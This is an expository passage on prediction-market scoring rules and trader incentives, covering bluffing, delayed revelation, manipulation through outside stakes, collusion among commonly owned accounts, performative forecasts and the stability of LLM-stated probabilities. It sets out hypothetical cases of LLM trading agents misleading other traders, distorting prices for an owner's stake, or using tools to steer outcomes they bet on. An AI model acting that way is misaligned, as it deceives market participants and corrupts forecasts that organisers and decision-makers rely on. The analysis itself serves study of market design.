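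| Traders' signals | A fixed number of trades | No fixed last trade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent given the outcome | Truthful betting is the unique equilibrium | Truthful betting is the unique equilibrium among those that end after finitely many trades |
| Independent outright | Truthful betting is not an equilibrium if anyone trades more than once | No equilibrium reveals all the information in finitely many trades |

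All four results assume risk-neutral traders who update by Bayes' rule and know how everyone's signals relate to the outcome. Uniqueness in the first row also requires that every signal changes its holder's belief and that different signals lead to different beliefs. The result in the second row requires that no combination of the other traders' signals makes one trader's signal worthless.

The proof of the first row shows that Ben's expected profit is b times

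H(Ben's signal | Ana's trade) − H(Ben's signal | outcome),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Ana cannot change the second term. She can reduce the first by revealing information that makes Ben's signal easier to predict, and the honest trade reveals the most. In the example with two tips, Ana's honest trade already gives the market a good idea of what Ben's tip is likely to be, so Ben has less left to sell.

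When signals are unconditionally independent, Ana's trade reveals nothing about Ben's signal. Suppose she pretends to have a different signal and Ben believes her. She loses the relative entropy between her true belief and her pretended one. She later earns the average relative entropy between those two beliefs after each is updated with Ben's signal. Averaging over Ben's possible signals before comparing the beliefs can only make them more alike, so her later profit is larger than her loss.

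The result for markets with no fixed end follows from this one. If an equilibrium revealed everything after some number of trades, the second-to-last trader would gain by bluffing and then trading again.

Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues also work out an equilibrium for a version of the game with two heads in which Ana can only trade honestly or act as if she had heads. With fair coins, she trades honestly two-thirds of the time and otherwise acts as if she had heads. Ben allows for this by moving the price to 0.75 instead of 1 when he has heads and she appears to have heads. Ana makes 28.8 dollars on average, compared with 21.6 from honesty and 34.7 from waiting, which the restriction rules out.

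When signals are independent, traders generally gain by waiting to reveal them. Gao, Zhang and Chen study this case in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, with a fixed order of trades. They assume that each signal remains informative and that traders can always recover it from an honest trade. The second assumption fails for the matching coins, which is why silence does not help Ana there. Under these conditions, if the traders are ranked by when they have their last turn, each one reveals nothing in any equilibrium until the trader ranked before them has finished. In the worst equilibrium, everyone waits for their own last turn.

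Even then, each trader's final trade is honest, so the closing price reflects everything the traders know. This is enough for an organiser who needs a forecast only when the market closes. But a company that checks the price every week to decide whether to delay a product may get no useful information from it until it is too late to act.

Laboratory evidence supports part of this theory. Gao and colleagues report that Jian and Sami tested human traders in 2010 with both kinds of signals and found the predicted behaviour when everyone knew the order of trading in advance.

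### Information that fits neither case

Informative signals cannot be both independent given the outcome and independent outright, and many are neither. For example, two analysts may read some of the same news, or use methods that tend to fail on the same questions. *Informational Substitutes* (2017), by Chen and Waggoner, extends the distinction to such cases. Traders rush to reveal substitutes and hold back complements for as long as possible. They may do neither if the information is a mixture of the two.

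Gao and colleagues examine a three-trade version in which Ana has two possible signals. If an equilibrium exists, she trades honestly, waits, or mixes. When she mixes, she always sets a misleading price after one signal, and after the other she sometimes sets that same price and sometimes reports her true belief. The paper gives an example with mixed information where honesty is an equilibrium, so strict independence given the outcome is sufficient for truthful betting but not necessary.

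Ban gives exact limits for a market on a number, such as a company's earnings, where each trader's estimate equals the true value plus a normally distributed error. If Ana and Ben have equally precise estimates and no shared starting forecast, reporting honestly and promptly is an equilibrium under the logarithmic score when the correlation between their errors is at least −0.5 and below 1. If Ana's typical error is half the size of Ben's, the correlation must be between about −0.37 and 0.5. Under the quadratic score, honesty is never an equilibrium for repeated forecasts of this kind. The choice of scoring rule can therefore affect whether returning traders are truthful, even though it doesn't change the best single trade.

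This matters for LLM agents because copies of the same model often make the same mistakes, as Begin and colleagues found. Under Ban's limits, equally well-informed copies still do better by being honest, but a better-informed copy could gain by misleading the others. The limits apply only loosely here because Ban's model assumes normally distributed errors, whereas Begin and colleagues measured whether answers were right or wrong.

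Whether a trader gains by misleading others can also depend on whether new information keeps arriving. *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions* (Ban, Azar and Mansour, 2017) models a public estimate that follows a random walk ending at the true value, and an expert who knows in advance a fixed share of each step still to come. Under the logarithmic score, this expert does best to announce the truth every time a new signal arrives. The paper also gives a simple example in which the expert does better to stay silent at first. In it, each signal is the true value plus or minus the same unknown amount, with equal chances, so anyone who has one signal above the true value and one below can average them to find it. The expert gets a signal on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, and the expert gets another on Tuesday. Honesty on Sunday gives the public a 50% chance of finding the true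 value on Monday, while silence gives the expert a 75% chance of being able to announce it first on Tuesday.

### Does the price get there in the end?

Bluffing and waiting delay information, but the price can still come to reflect it eventually. Ostrovsky (2012) proves that, for a broad class of contracts he calls separable, the price in every equilibrium converges to the value implied by all the traders' combined information.

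Separability rules out a particular kind of deadlock. Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan (2012), in *Designing Informative Securities*, define a contract as non-separable if some prior makes both of these true:

- in every possible state of the world, every trader's own information implies the same value v for the contract;
- in at least one possible state, their combined information implies a value other than v.

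A contract is separable if no prior can leave the traders agreeing on an estimate that differs from the value their combined information would reveal. The contract on matching coins is non-separable because, with two fair coins, each trader's estimate stays at 0.5 whichever side they see. The contract on two heads is separable. A trader who sees tails knows that it is worth nothing, so the two can agree on a positive value in every state only if neither could have seen tails, and then both already know the answer.

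Ostrovsky's theorem covers a market in which traders take turns indefinitely. In equilibrium, each trader's forecasts must settle down, because no one can predict which way they will move next. If they settled on the wrong value for a separable contract, at least one trader would disagree with the price and could make a small expected profit at every remaining turn. Because the turns never end, these profits would add up without limit, and the trader would take them. The price therefore cannot settle on the wrong value.

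Conversely, the theorem shows that for any non-separable contract, there is a prior and an equilibrium in which no information reaches the price. Even when prices do converge, they may do so slowly, and when signals are independent, they never finish converging in a finite number of trades. Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan also noted that economists had not established whether these markets always have an equilibrium.

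An organiser can sometimes remove a deadlock by adding a contract. In one example, a political analyst knows whether a candidate's result in the Iowa caucus will match their result in the general election, and an Iowan knows who will win the caucus. Together they know who will win the election, but separately each gives the candidate a 0.5 chance of winning it. If the organiser also opens a market on the caucus, the Iowan trades there first, and the analyst can use the new price to trade on the election. But to guarantee that no arrangement of information leads to deadlock, the organiser may need almost half as many contracts as there are states of the world.

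When signals are independent given the outcome, a price that nobody wants to change is better evidence that traders have little information left to add. In *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) measure the value of a trader's information by how much it would reduce uncertainty about the outcome. If each of n traders has at most ε left to contribute, all of them together have at most nε. This limit does not hold for the matching fair coins because they are not independent given the outcome.

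### Paying less for later trades

Since traders bluff or wait to make money later, an organiser can try paying less for later trades. In the discounted LMSR that Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues propose, the i-th trade pays

δ^(i−1) b ln(p′/p),

where δ is between 0 and 1. The factor in front multiplies gains and losses alike, so it does not change the best price for someone making a single trade. It reduces the profit from coming back.

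Their convergence result applies to two traders with independent signals who take turns trading, with the discount applied after each pair of trades. Let D_n be the expected relative entropy between the fully informed probability and the price after n trades. In an undiscounted market, the expected profit still available is b·D_n. Let C be the sum of the profits each trader could earn by trading alone from the starting price, divided by the total profit available if they combined their information. For complements, C is below 1.

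In equilibrium, each trader must earn at least what they could make alone. Profit that they leave until after k pairs of trades shrinks by a factor of δ^k, so they cannot afford to leave too much. This gives the bound

D_2k ≤ D_0 (1 − C)/(1 − δ^k).

The same argument applies from each later point in the market. If C never falls below 0.75 during trading, a discount of δ = 0.9 guarantees that the remaining distance shrinks by a factor of at least 1.75 about every 11 trades. With δ = 0.99, this takes about 115 trades. Ostrovsky's theorem gives no comparable guarantee of speed.

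A steep discount also reduces the reward for people who learn something new late in the market, and it does not eliminate bluffing. In the coin example, where Ben takes trades at face value, Ana gives up eight cents to make 460 dollars. Honesty would be the better choice for her only if the discount cut her second payment to less than 0.02% of its normal size.

Ban proposes a different discount, which scales each forecast's score according to when the trader made it. Someone who replaces a forecast r from time t′ with r′ at time t receives

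k(t) s_i(r′) − k(t′) s_i(r),

where k falls over time and all scores are zero or negative. Under mild conditions, a steep enough fall makes prompt honesty an equilibrium. The exception is when one trader's signal and the outcome together determine the other trader's signal, as they do with the matching coins. The organiser also has to know enough about the traders' information to decide how steep the fall should be. And because later scores count for less, a trader can reduce a negative score just by repeating the current forecast, so the market pays some people who contribute nothing.

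### Several agents with one owner

An owner of several agents earns no extra profit in an MSR by splitting one trade among them. If three of the owner's agents trade one after another, moving the forecast from r₀ to r₁, r₂ and then r₃, the intermediate scores cancel, as they do for the market maker. The owner receives s_i(r₃) − s_i(r₀), the same as a single agent would earn by making the whole move.

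If an outsider trades between two of the owner's agents, the owner is in Ana's position. One agent can sell the matching-coins contract at the start, and another can correct the price after Ben's trade. Each agent trades only once, and the second trades honestly. The first wins or loses about two dollars, which looks like an ordinary small bet. Limiting every account to one trade would not prevent this strategy, although it would appear to make every trader myopic.

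The first agent should trade honestly if it is trying to maximise only its own profit, because it will never trade again, but it should bluff if it is trying to maximise the owner's total. The owner collects that total and writes the prompts, so they have a reason to tell the agents to maximise it. Even an independent agent has a reason to consider its later trades if its prompt sets a goal for all its rounds, as some of Galanis's prompts did.

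Common ownership can also remove competition that would have made traders honest. Suppose a third trader, Ada, joins the earlier market on two heads and sees the same coin as Ana. The order of trading is Ana, Ada, Ben, Ana, Ada. If Ana and Ada are rivals, Ada has no reason to wait for Ben, because Ana would trade before her in the next round and take the profit. Ana can foresee that Ada would reveal the coin on her first turn, so Ana reveals it first and makes 21.6 dollars. Bluffing would not help Ana, because Ada would correct the price before Ben traded. If Ana and Ada have the same owner, both can wait until Ben has traded, and the owner makes 34.7 dollars. Many LLM agents in a fleet may hold the same information because they read the same sources, but they will compete to reveal it only if they work for different people or for their own separate accounts.

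Someone who owns several traders does not always gain by misleading others. If all the traders' signals are independent given the outcome, the group's combined signals are also independent of everyone else's given the outcome. The group is then like a single trader whose information is a substitute for the outsiders' information, and its owner does best to reveal everything immediately.

Agents with different owners could agree to copy the two-account bluff, but they would first have to settle how to divide the profit. The agent that bluffs expects to lose money, and the one that trades after Ben makes 460 dollars. The first has no reason to take part unless the second pays it or promises to swap roles in another market. Someone who owns both accounts does not have this problem, so an organiser who relies on a one-trade limit has to apply it to owners, not accounts.

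## What if the agent has a stake outside the market?

The traders discussed so far wanted only trading profit, even when they bluffed. Some traders also gain from the price, from the event, or from what other people do after reading the forecast. A company may want a market to show that its product will probably succeed, and a programmer who bets on a release date may be able to delay the release. An LLM agent can get such a stake from its owner, who writes its instructions, and may be able to act on it through tools outside the market. The MSR still pays for accuracy, but that payment is only part of what the agent or its owner can gain.

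### A stake in the price

Suppose an agent believes an event has probability p and makes one trade in an LMSR, moving the price from r to x. Its owner also receives K times the new price from somewhere else. The expected total is

b [p ln(x/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − x)/(1 − r))] + Kx.

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

x − p = K x(1 − x)/b.

Without a stake, K is zero and the best price is p. With p = 0.5, b = 100 and K = 50, the equation becomes x² + x − 1 = 0, so the best price is about 0.62. Moving the price there instead of to the honest 0.5 costs the agent $2.87 in expected trading profit and brings its owner $5.90.

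The distortion depends on K/b. Raising b to 1,000 lowers the price to 0.51 but raises the organiser's maximum loss from $69 to $693. K may be large if the owner holds a big position elsewhere. Chen and Pennock describe a model by Dimitrov and Sami in which a trader distorts one market to mislead someone who is about to trade in a second market, then trades in that second market after them.

An observer who knows K can solve the equation for p, so a known stake need not hide any information. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2011) reaches a similar conclusion for markets in which other traders respond. If everyone knows about the stake, there is often an equilibrium in which the trader who has it makes a costly move to gain the others' trust, and the price comes to reflect all the information.

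Suppose Ana's private information puts the probability at either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal chances. Ben has no information of his own and trades after her in an LMSR with b = 100. Ana also receives 100 dollars times the final price. If Ben treated a price of 0.7 as Ana's true belief, she could profit by moving the price there even when she believed 0.3, because she would give up 33.9 dollars in the market and gain 40 from the higher final price. Ben therefore has reason to doubt a price of 0.7. But if she believed 0.3, moving to 0.73 would cost her 40 dollars, which would cancel the gain. If Ana believes 0.7, she can prove it by moving to 0.73, at a cost of 22 cents, and Ben then moves the price back to 0.7.

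This breaks down if Ben doesn't know whether Ana has a stake. Suppose the chance that she has one is one half. An Ana with good news and no stake stops at 0.7, so Ben can't dismiss that price, and an Ana with bad news and a stake can imitate her. In one equilibrium she does so 18% of the time, and Ben responds to 0.7 by moving the price to 0.64, which is too low if Ana was honest and far too high if she wasn't. Chen, Gao and colleagues find that a large enough stake undermines trust in this way whenever other traders are unsure whether it exists. Owners of LLM agents rarely publish the agents' instructions, so other traders often won't know whether an agent has a stake.

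Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes compensating an expert for whatever she loses when an honest forecast leads to a decision she dislikes, so the organiser must know the size of that loss. Huang and Shoham's *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* considers a manipulator who wants the highest possible price and does not care about money. In their one-round market scoring rule, the manipulator randomly imitates traders who have received the most favourable information. Huang and Shoham suggest limiting how far one trade can move the price, although this can also stop an honest trader from moving the price to their own belief.

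### Do other traders undo the manipulation?

In an MSR, the next trader can profit from a manipulator's loss. In the example with K = 50, a trader who also believes 0.5 can expect to make 2.87 dollars by moving the price back from 0.62 to 0.5, exactly the amount the manipulator gave up. With K = 200, the manipulator moves the price to 0.81, and the next trader can expect to make 24 dollars by moving it back.

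Hanson and Ryan Oprea built a model on this idea in 2009. In it, prices can become more accurate on average when other traders are less sure what price a manipulator wants, because informed trading becomes more profitable. A laboratory market they reported with David Porter in 2006 supports the optimistic view. Some participants had an incentive to push the price up, but the others adjusted the offers they would accept, and prices were no less accurate.

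Evidence from a live prediction market site is less reassuring. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) placed bets at random in 817 markets on Manifold, whose users could convert their winnings into charitable donations. They raised the price by five percentage points in one group of markets, lowered it by five in another and left a third alone. This opened a ten-point gap between the first two groups, which other traders could close if they recognised the bets as uninformative.

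| Time after the bets | Remaining gap, in percentage points | Share undone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

Busier markets recovered faster. In markets with at least the median number of traders, traders undid 33% of the price change in the first week, compared with 17% in the rest. The figure was 47% for questions that also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus and 23% for other questions, though this difference was only marginally significant. Bots that look for mispriced markets do much of the trading on Manifold, but they did not remove the effect. In a follow-up with 110 markets that paid out in a currency redeemable for dollars, prices again recovered only partly during the week that Rasooly and Rozzi followed them.

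These markets were small. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded from their main experiment any that would have cost more than 200 units of play money, about two dollars, to move by five points. Larger markets would give traders more reason to correct an error. A five-point change is also small enough to look like a response to news, and only traders who are confident that a manipulated price is wrong can profit from correcting it. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, traders who kept their own beliefs undid about 40% of a manipulation, while traders who adopted the market price as their belief undid none of it.

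A manipulator can also trade just before the decision-maker looks at the price. Other traders can still earn a reward for correcting the price, but their correction may come too late to affect the decision.

### Power over the outcome

A programmer knows that her team will finish on time unless she delays the work. The market probability of an on-time release is 0.9. In an LMSR with b = 100, she can raise this to 0.99, finish the work and make 9.5 dollars. Or she can raise the probability of a late release from 0.1 to 0.99, delay the work and make 229 dollars. The forecast of a late release is honest, because by then she does expect one. She profits by causing an event that others thought unlikely, and the less likely they thought it was, the more she makes.

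Two people who both influence the outcome can exploit the market together without talking to each other. In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das study a market on the average of two votes, each 0 or 1. The voters, Ana and Ben, each have a private signal that determines their honest vote. Ana trades first, Ben may get to trade after her, and then both vote. If Ben doesn't trade, he votes honestly.

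Suppose that Ben is certain to trade, the price starts at 0.5 and b = 100. Ana moves the price to 0.2, which reveals that she will vote 0, since that vote now earns her more. Ben then moves the price to 0 and votes 0 as well. Ana makes 47 dollars and Ben makes 22.3, which together are the most the market maker can lose. Ana stops at 0.2 because at any lower price Ben would earn more by voting 1, which would make the average vote 0.5, and moving the price to 0.5. At 0.2, both options earn him 22.3 dollars.

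The final price in this equilibrium is perfectly accurate but contains no information about either person's private signal. An organiser who judged the market by its forecasting record would therefore find no fault with it.

The chance that Ben will not trade can restore some honesty to Ana's trading, but only if that chance is high. If Ana is 52% sure that Ben's signal matches hers, she abandons the collusive strategy only when he has more than an 83% chance of staying out. If she is 82% sure, the threshold is 96%. Above the threshold, Ana moves the price to the average vote she expects. Other people can then work out her signal from the price, provided her signal is related to Ben's. She still votes to suit her bet.

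Chakraborty and Das point to Augur, a prediction platform whose participants could bet on questions and also vote on how to settle them. LLM agents with tools could be in the same position. An agent that writes code for a project, or helps decide whether a market's event has happened, should not also trade on the result.

If the people with the best information also influence the outcome, excluding them loses much of the information the market is meant to collect. Chen and Pennock describe an alternative by Shi, Conitzer and Guo, who design scoring rules that never reward a trader for harming the organiser's interests. The rules pay each trader enough in the organiser's preferred outcome to outweigh anything they could gain by preventing it. If n traders each trade once, the worst-case cost is roughly n times that of an ordinary MSR.

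### When a decision depends on the forecast

Companies and governments often want forecasts to help them choose between options. In 1999, Hanson proposed running a separate market on the consequences of each option. The organiser chooses one option, settles the bets on it and cancels the rest. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this can reward false forecasts. Chen, Kash and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014) with a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, depending on which has the higher probability of making a profit according to the markets.

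The current forecasts are two-thirds for solar and two-fifths for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar has a one-third chance. If she corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and cancels the solar bets, so she earns nothing. If she also moves the wind forecast to zero, the company chooses solar and cancels the wind bets, so her false forecast costs her nothing. Under the quadratic rule with b = 100, she expects to make 22 dollars from her solar correction, but the company chooses the investment she considers worse. She trades only once, so a ban on repeat trading would not prevent this.

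Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that a market of this kind can guarantee the usual incentive for honesty only if the organiser gives every option some chance of being chosen and divides each payment by the probability it gave the chosen option. Suppose the company picks its preferred investment 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. It pays the ordinary amount divided by 0.95 when it picks the preferred investment, and 20 times the ordinary amount when it picks the other. If the trader is honest, she still expects to make 22 dollars from her solar forecast. If she lies about wind, she expects to lose 32 dollars on that forecast, for an overall loss of about 10 dollars.

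The remedy forces the company to choose the investment it considers worse one time in 20. It also makes payments very uneven. A trader may need a deposit 20 times as large as usual, and a trader who dislikes risk will be even more reluctant to trade until the price matches their belief.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can affect an event even when no one makes a formal decision. If a newspaper reports that a bank will probably collapse, the bank's customers may withdraw their money and cause the collapse. The theory of scoring rules traditionally excluded such cases. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes McCarthy's 1956 assumption that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event.

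Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasts that can influence the outcomes they predict. They write f(x) for the probability the forecaster would assign to the outcome after publishing the forecast x. A forecast is a fixed point if f(x) = x, meaning that the forecaster still believes it once they take people's reactions to it into account. This is the natural meaning of honesty here, since the forecaster's belief depends on the report.

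Proper scoring rules do not generally reward fixed points. The one-trade proof left out the expected score of the old forecast because the trader could not change it. A trader who can influence the event changes the expected scores of both the old forecast and the new one. For example, suppose f(x) = 0.7 + 0.25(x − 0.7), so the only fixed point is 0.7, and every four-point change in the forecast changes the event's probability by one point. The market uses the quadratic rule with b = 100.

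| Starting price | New price | Probability after people react | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.725 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.675 | 9 |

The trader's best price is 0.8 if the market starts at 0.5 and 0.6 if it starts at 0.9. In both cases, moving the price past the fixed point pushes the event's probability further from the old forecast, which makes the old forecast score worse. The best report now depends on what earlier traders did.

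Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never a fixed point, except possibly when it assigns some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. They also simulated 948 random cases, each with five possible outcomes and a forecaster who maximised a quadratic score. The distance between the best forecast and the probabilities that resulted from it averaged 0.10, out of a possible 1.41. The cases were artificial, so the average does not show how large the error would be in a real market.

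Some events have several fixed points. In the paper's bank example, forecasts of a run at 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove accurate. With b = 1, the expected quadratic score is 0.82 for the 10% and 90% forecasts and 0.52 for the 60% forecast. The score therefore gives a forecaster a reason to avoid 60%, but no reason to prefer 10%, which would probably save the bank, over 90%, which would probably ruin it.

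For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to design a scoring rule under which the forecast with the highest expected score is as close to accurate as the organiser likes, given a limit on the forecaster's influence on the outcome. But the penalty for a given error has to vary enormously with the probability. An organiser might have to pay millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the forecast arbitrarily close to accuracy. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate the outcome in a model that allows for audits.

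Dividing influence among many traders also helps. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a market's forecast comes close to a fixed point if each trader has only a small effect on it. An LMSR with a few well-funded LLM agents does not meet this condition, because the last agent to trade can set the price alone. How much this matters also depends on whether an agent considers its own influence. An agent that treats the event's probability as given, and updates its forecast after seeing how people react, can settle on a fixed point without trying to steer the outcome.

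### Prizes for rank

Forecasting tournaments often reward the best scores, so finishing first can matter more than scoring well. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 70% chance, and the one with the best score on this question wins a prize. If all ten report 0.7, they tie and each has a 10% chance of winning. A forecaster who reports 0.71 while the others report 0.7 wins outright if the event happens, which raises their chance of winning to 70%.

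The others have the same reason to move. In one equilibrium, seven forecasters report 1 and three report 0. Each again has a 10% chance of the prize, and nobody can do better by switching. A forecaster who went back to 0.7 would certainly lose, because someone at one of the extremes always scores better. Ranking the forecasters by a proper scoring rule does not help, because a forecaster with a terrible score does no worse than one who comes second.

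The same thing can happen with trading profits. In an LMSR with b = 100, a trader who believes 0.7 and moves the price there from 0.5 will make at most 33.6 dollars. If a rival has already made 50 dollars, this trade cannot win a prize for the highest profit. Moving the price to 0.95 makes 64 dollars if the event happens, which gives the trader a 70% chance of winning, but loses 230 dollars if it does not. The expected loss is 24 dollars, compared with an expected profit of 8 dollars from the honest trade. The trader will give up that 32-dollar difference for a 70% chance at the prize if the prize is worth more than about 46 dollars (32 / 0.7).

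A prize for ranking first can encourage traders to overstate their confidence. Manifold, for example, ranks its users by monthly earnings. For LLM agents, the prize may go to a developer who wants first place on a public leaderboard. Selection can have a similar effect even if no agent knows about the prize. If a developer tests 20 versions of an agent on a few questions and keeps the most profitable, a version that overstates its confidence and gets lucky may beat an honest one. Testing on many unrelated questions makes this less likely, because overconfident trades lose money on average.

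## Does an LLM agent hold one probability to report?

The one-trade proof assumes the agent has a belief p. With an LLM agent, it isn't obvious what p refers to, because another run or another prompt may produce a different number. A scoring rule can reward an agent for reporting its belief only if something about the agent counts as that belief.

### Four candidates

The obvious candidate is the stated probability, the number a model writes when asked how likely an event is. Code can turn it directly into a trade, as Begin and colleagues did. But a stated probability can look like the result of a calculation the model never ran. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro test results for an invented protein and asked for the probability that it belonged to each of four classes. The model recognised that the problem needed a simulation, which it had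 no tool to run. It described the simulation anyway and gave one class a probability of 0.85, when the correct answer was 0.26. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and answered 0.27.

An average over many runs is steadier than a single answer. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), for example, takes the mean of three forecasts for each input. But an agent that asks the model once before trading acts on one draw and does not have the average. The average also depends on the prompt, so different wording may change it.

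Researchers who can see token probabilities can also ask a yes-or-no question and divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". This share measures how likely the model is to write "Yes", which need not match how likely the event is. For example, a model that has worked out a 70% chance of rain and must give a one-word forecast should write "Yes" every time. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) reports that, on problems where the correct uncertainty is known, the uncertainty in the raw token probabilities had almost no correlation with the correct uncertainty (−0.001), although calibration raised the correlation to 0.74. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a model so that its share of "Yes" is a forecast, but this isn't guaranteed for a model without that training.

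The last candidate is a value decoded from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. Researchers train a small separate model, called a probe, to read the activations and output whether the LLM treats a sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe testing one set of probes on sentences with negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, note that researchers usually train probes on labelled examples, so a probe's output may partly reflect the labels instead of the model's own beliefs.

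The choice between these methods often depends on practical limits. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) uses written probabilities because token probabilities and repeated sampling were both infeasible at the study's scale.

### Should any of these count as a belief?

Some researchers think an LLM has no beliefs to report. Herrmann and Levinstein quote Murray Shanahan's argument that an LLM doesn't really know anything, because all it does at bottom is predict sequences. They reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet people track the truth in some areas because doing so helps them reproduce. A model may likewise predict text better if it keeps track of which statements are true. This argument shows only that LLMs could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that LLMs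 may turn out to have none.

They propose four requirements for treating something inside an LLM as a belief:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model ought to know.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys the laws of probability and stays the same when someone rephrases the question.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across different subjects.
- Use: it helps determine what the model does.

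Yamin and colleagues test the last requirement by comparing an agent's stated beliefs with its decisions. Whether the stated beliefs are stable is a separate question. A trader about to report a probability needs coherent beliefs first, because the proof assumes a single p, and there is no single p if rephrasing the question changes the answer.

Nobody should expect an LLM agent to be perfectly coherent. Filbry and colleagues cite Simon Goldstein's argument that an LLM whose probabilities are sampled text cannot be ideally rational. People aren't ideally rational either, and Herrmann and Levinstein ask only for enough coherence to make talk of belief useful. In a prediction market, one can judge how much incoherence is too much by calculating how much money the agent loses because of it.

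### How far the number moves

When the prompt stays the same, recent models give fairly stable answers. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) ran a forecasting system five times on each of 50 Polymarket questions. The standard deviation of the five answers averaged 0.041 with GPT-5.4 and 0.039 with GPT-5.4-mini. *CFOs Meet LLMs* repeated each of 6,075 prompts three times, and differences between prompts accounted for about 96% of the variance in the forecasts.

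Rewording a question can change an LLM's answer more than repeating it does. Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, in separate conversations, about the death toll from direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027. It gave a 3% chance of "at least 1,000 deaths" and a 10% chance that the toll would "reach four figures". Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, answered 20% and 10%. The second wording raised Gemini's estimate but lowered Gemma's, so an organiser could not correct for the wording by applying the same adjustment to every agent.

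*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* found that ordinary paraphrases mostly do not have this effect, but presenting the same evidence in a different order does. This matters for trading agents because they read news in whatever order a search tool returns it.

Irrelevant remarks also change the answers. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, showed GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probabilities of various returns on the next day, with each question in a separate conversation. Adding a note that the user had drunk coffee that morning, or that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made the answers less consistent with one another. One of the largest increases in inconsistency came from a note that the user had a "gut" feeling that the probability was around 70%.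 This is likely because the same note accompanied every question. If it pulls all the answers towards 70%, the probability given for an event might rise from 30% to 35% while the probability of its opposite stays at 70%, so the two sum to 105%.

Psychologists call this pull towards a number anchoring. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reviews research that found weaker anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes a finding by Owusu and Feldman that models with low confidence remain susceptible to anchoring even when they are accurate, while models that are confidently wrong can resist it. A model should have low confidence on many prediction market questions.

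The market price is a different kind of anchor, because a sensible trader should learn from it. For questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes the crowd's estimate as the most powerful single input a model can get. An agent can still lose money by departing from the price for poor reasons. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) discusses an earlier test in which the best LLM forecaster saw the market price and got a Brier score of 0.109, while the price alone got a better score of 0.096. The AIA system also saw the price and scored 0.075. If those prices had been the starting forecasts in quadratic MSRs with b = 100, the earlier forecaster would have lost an average of $2.60 per question by moving the price to its own forecasts, and the AIA system would have made $4.20.

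A probability can also drift as an agent rereads its own output. If a rational forecaster expects to believe 0.8 tomorrow, it should already believe 0.8 today. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites experiments on synthetic data in which LLMs violated it. The paper tracks how a model's predictive distribution moves as the model conditions on its own answers. Galanis's trading agents similarly conditioned on their own output, since their prompts included their earlier justifications.

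An LLM's answers can stay consistent even when its internal belief changes. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a game of twenty questions, in which the model must secretly choose a target and keep it throughout. The paper distinguishes between contradicting earlier answers and changing the target while all the answers remain compatible.

### What random variation costs

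Suppose an agent's answers average 0.7, but on each run the model writes 0.6 or 0.8 with equal chances. Take 0.7 as its central belief, and suppose that this is also the right probability given everything the traders know. In an LMSR with b = 100, the expected loss from moving the price to 0.6 or 0.8 instead of 0.7 is

100 × [0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4)] = 2.16 dollars for a report of 0.6,

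100 × [0.7 ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2)] = 2.82 dollars for a report of 0.8.

The average is about 2.5 dollars. If the market starts at 0.5, the agent still makes 5.7 dollars on average, compared with 8.2 for a steady report of 0.7.

The agent loses more if it trades repeatedly. An opponent who moves the price back to 0.7 after each of the agent's trades expects to make the 2.5 dollars that the agent gave up. When the agent trades again, the price is already right, so the agent has nothing to gain and expects to lose another 2.5 dollars. Over 20 such rounds, it expects to lose about 50 dollars to the opponent. The market maker pays none of this, because each round ends at the price where it began. The opponent may not need private information, since averaging the agent's past trades would give a good estimate of 0.7.

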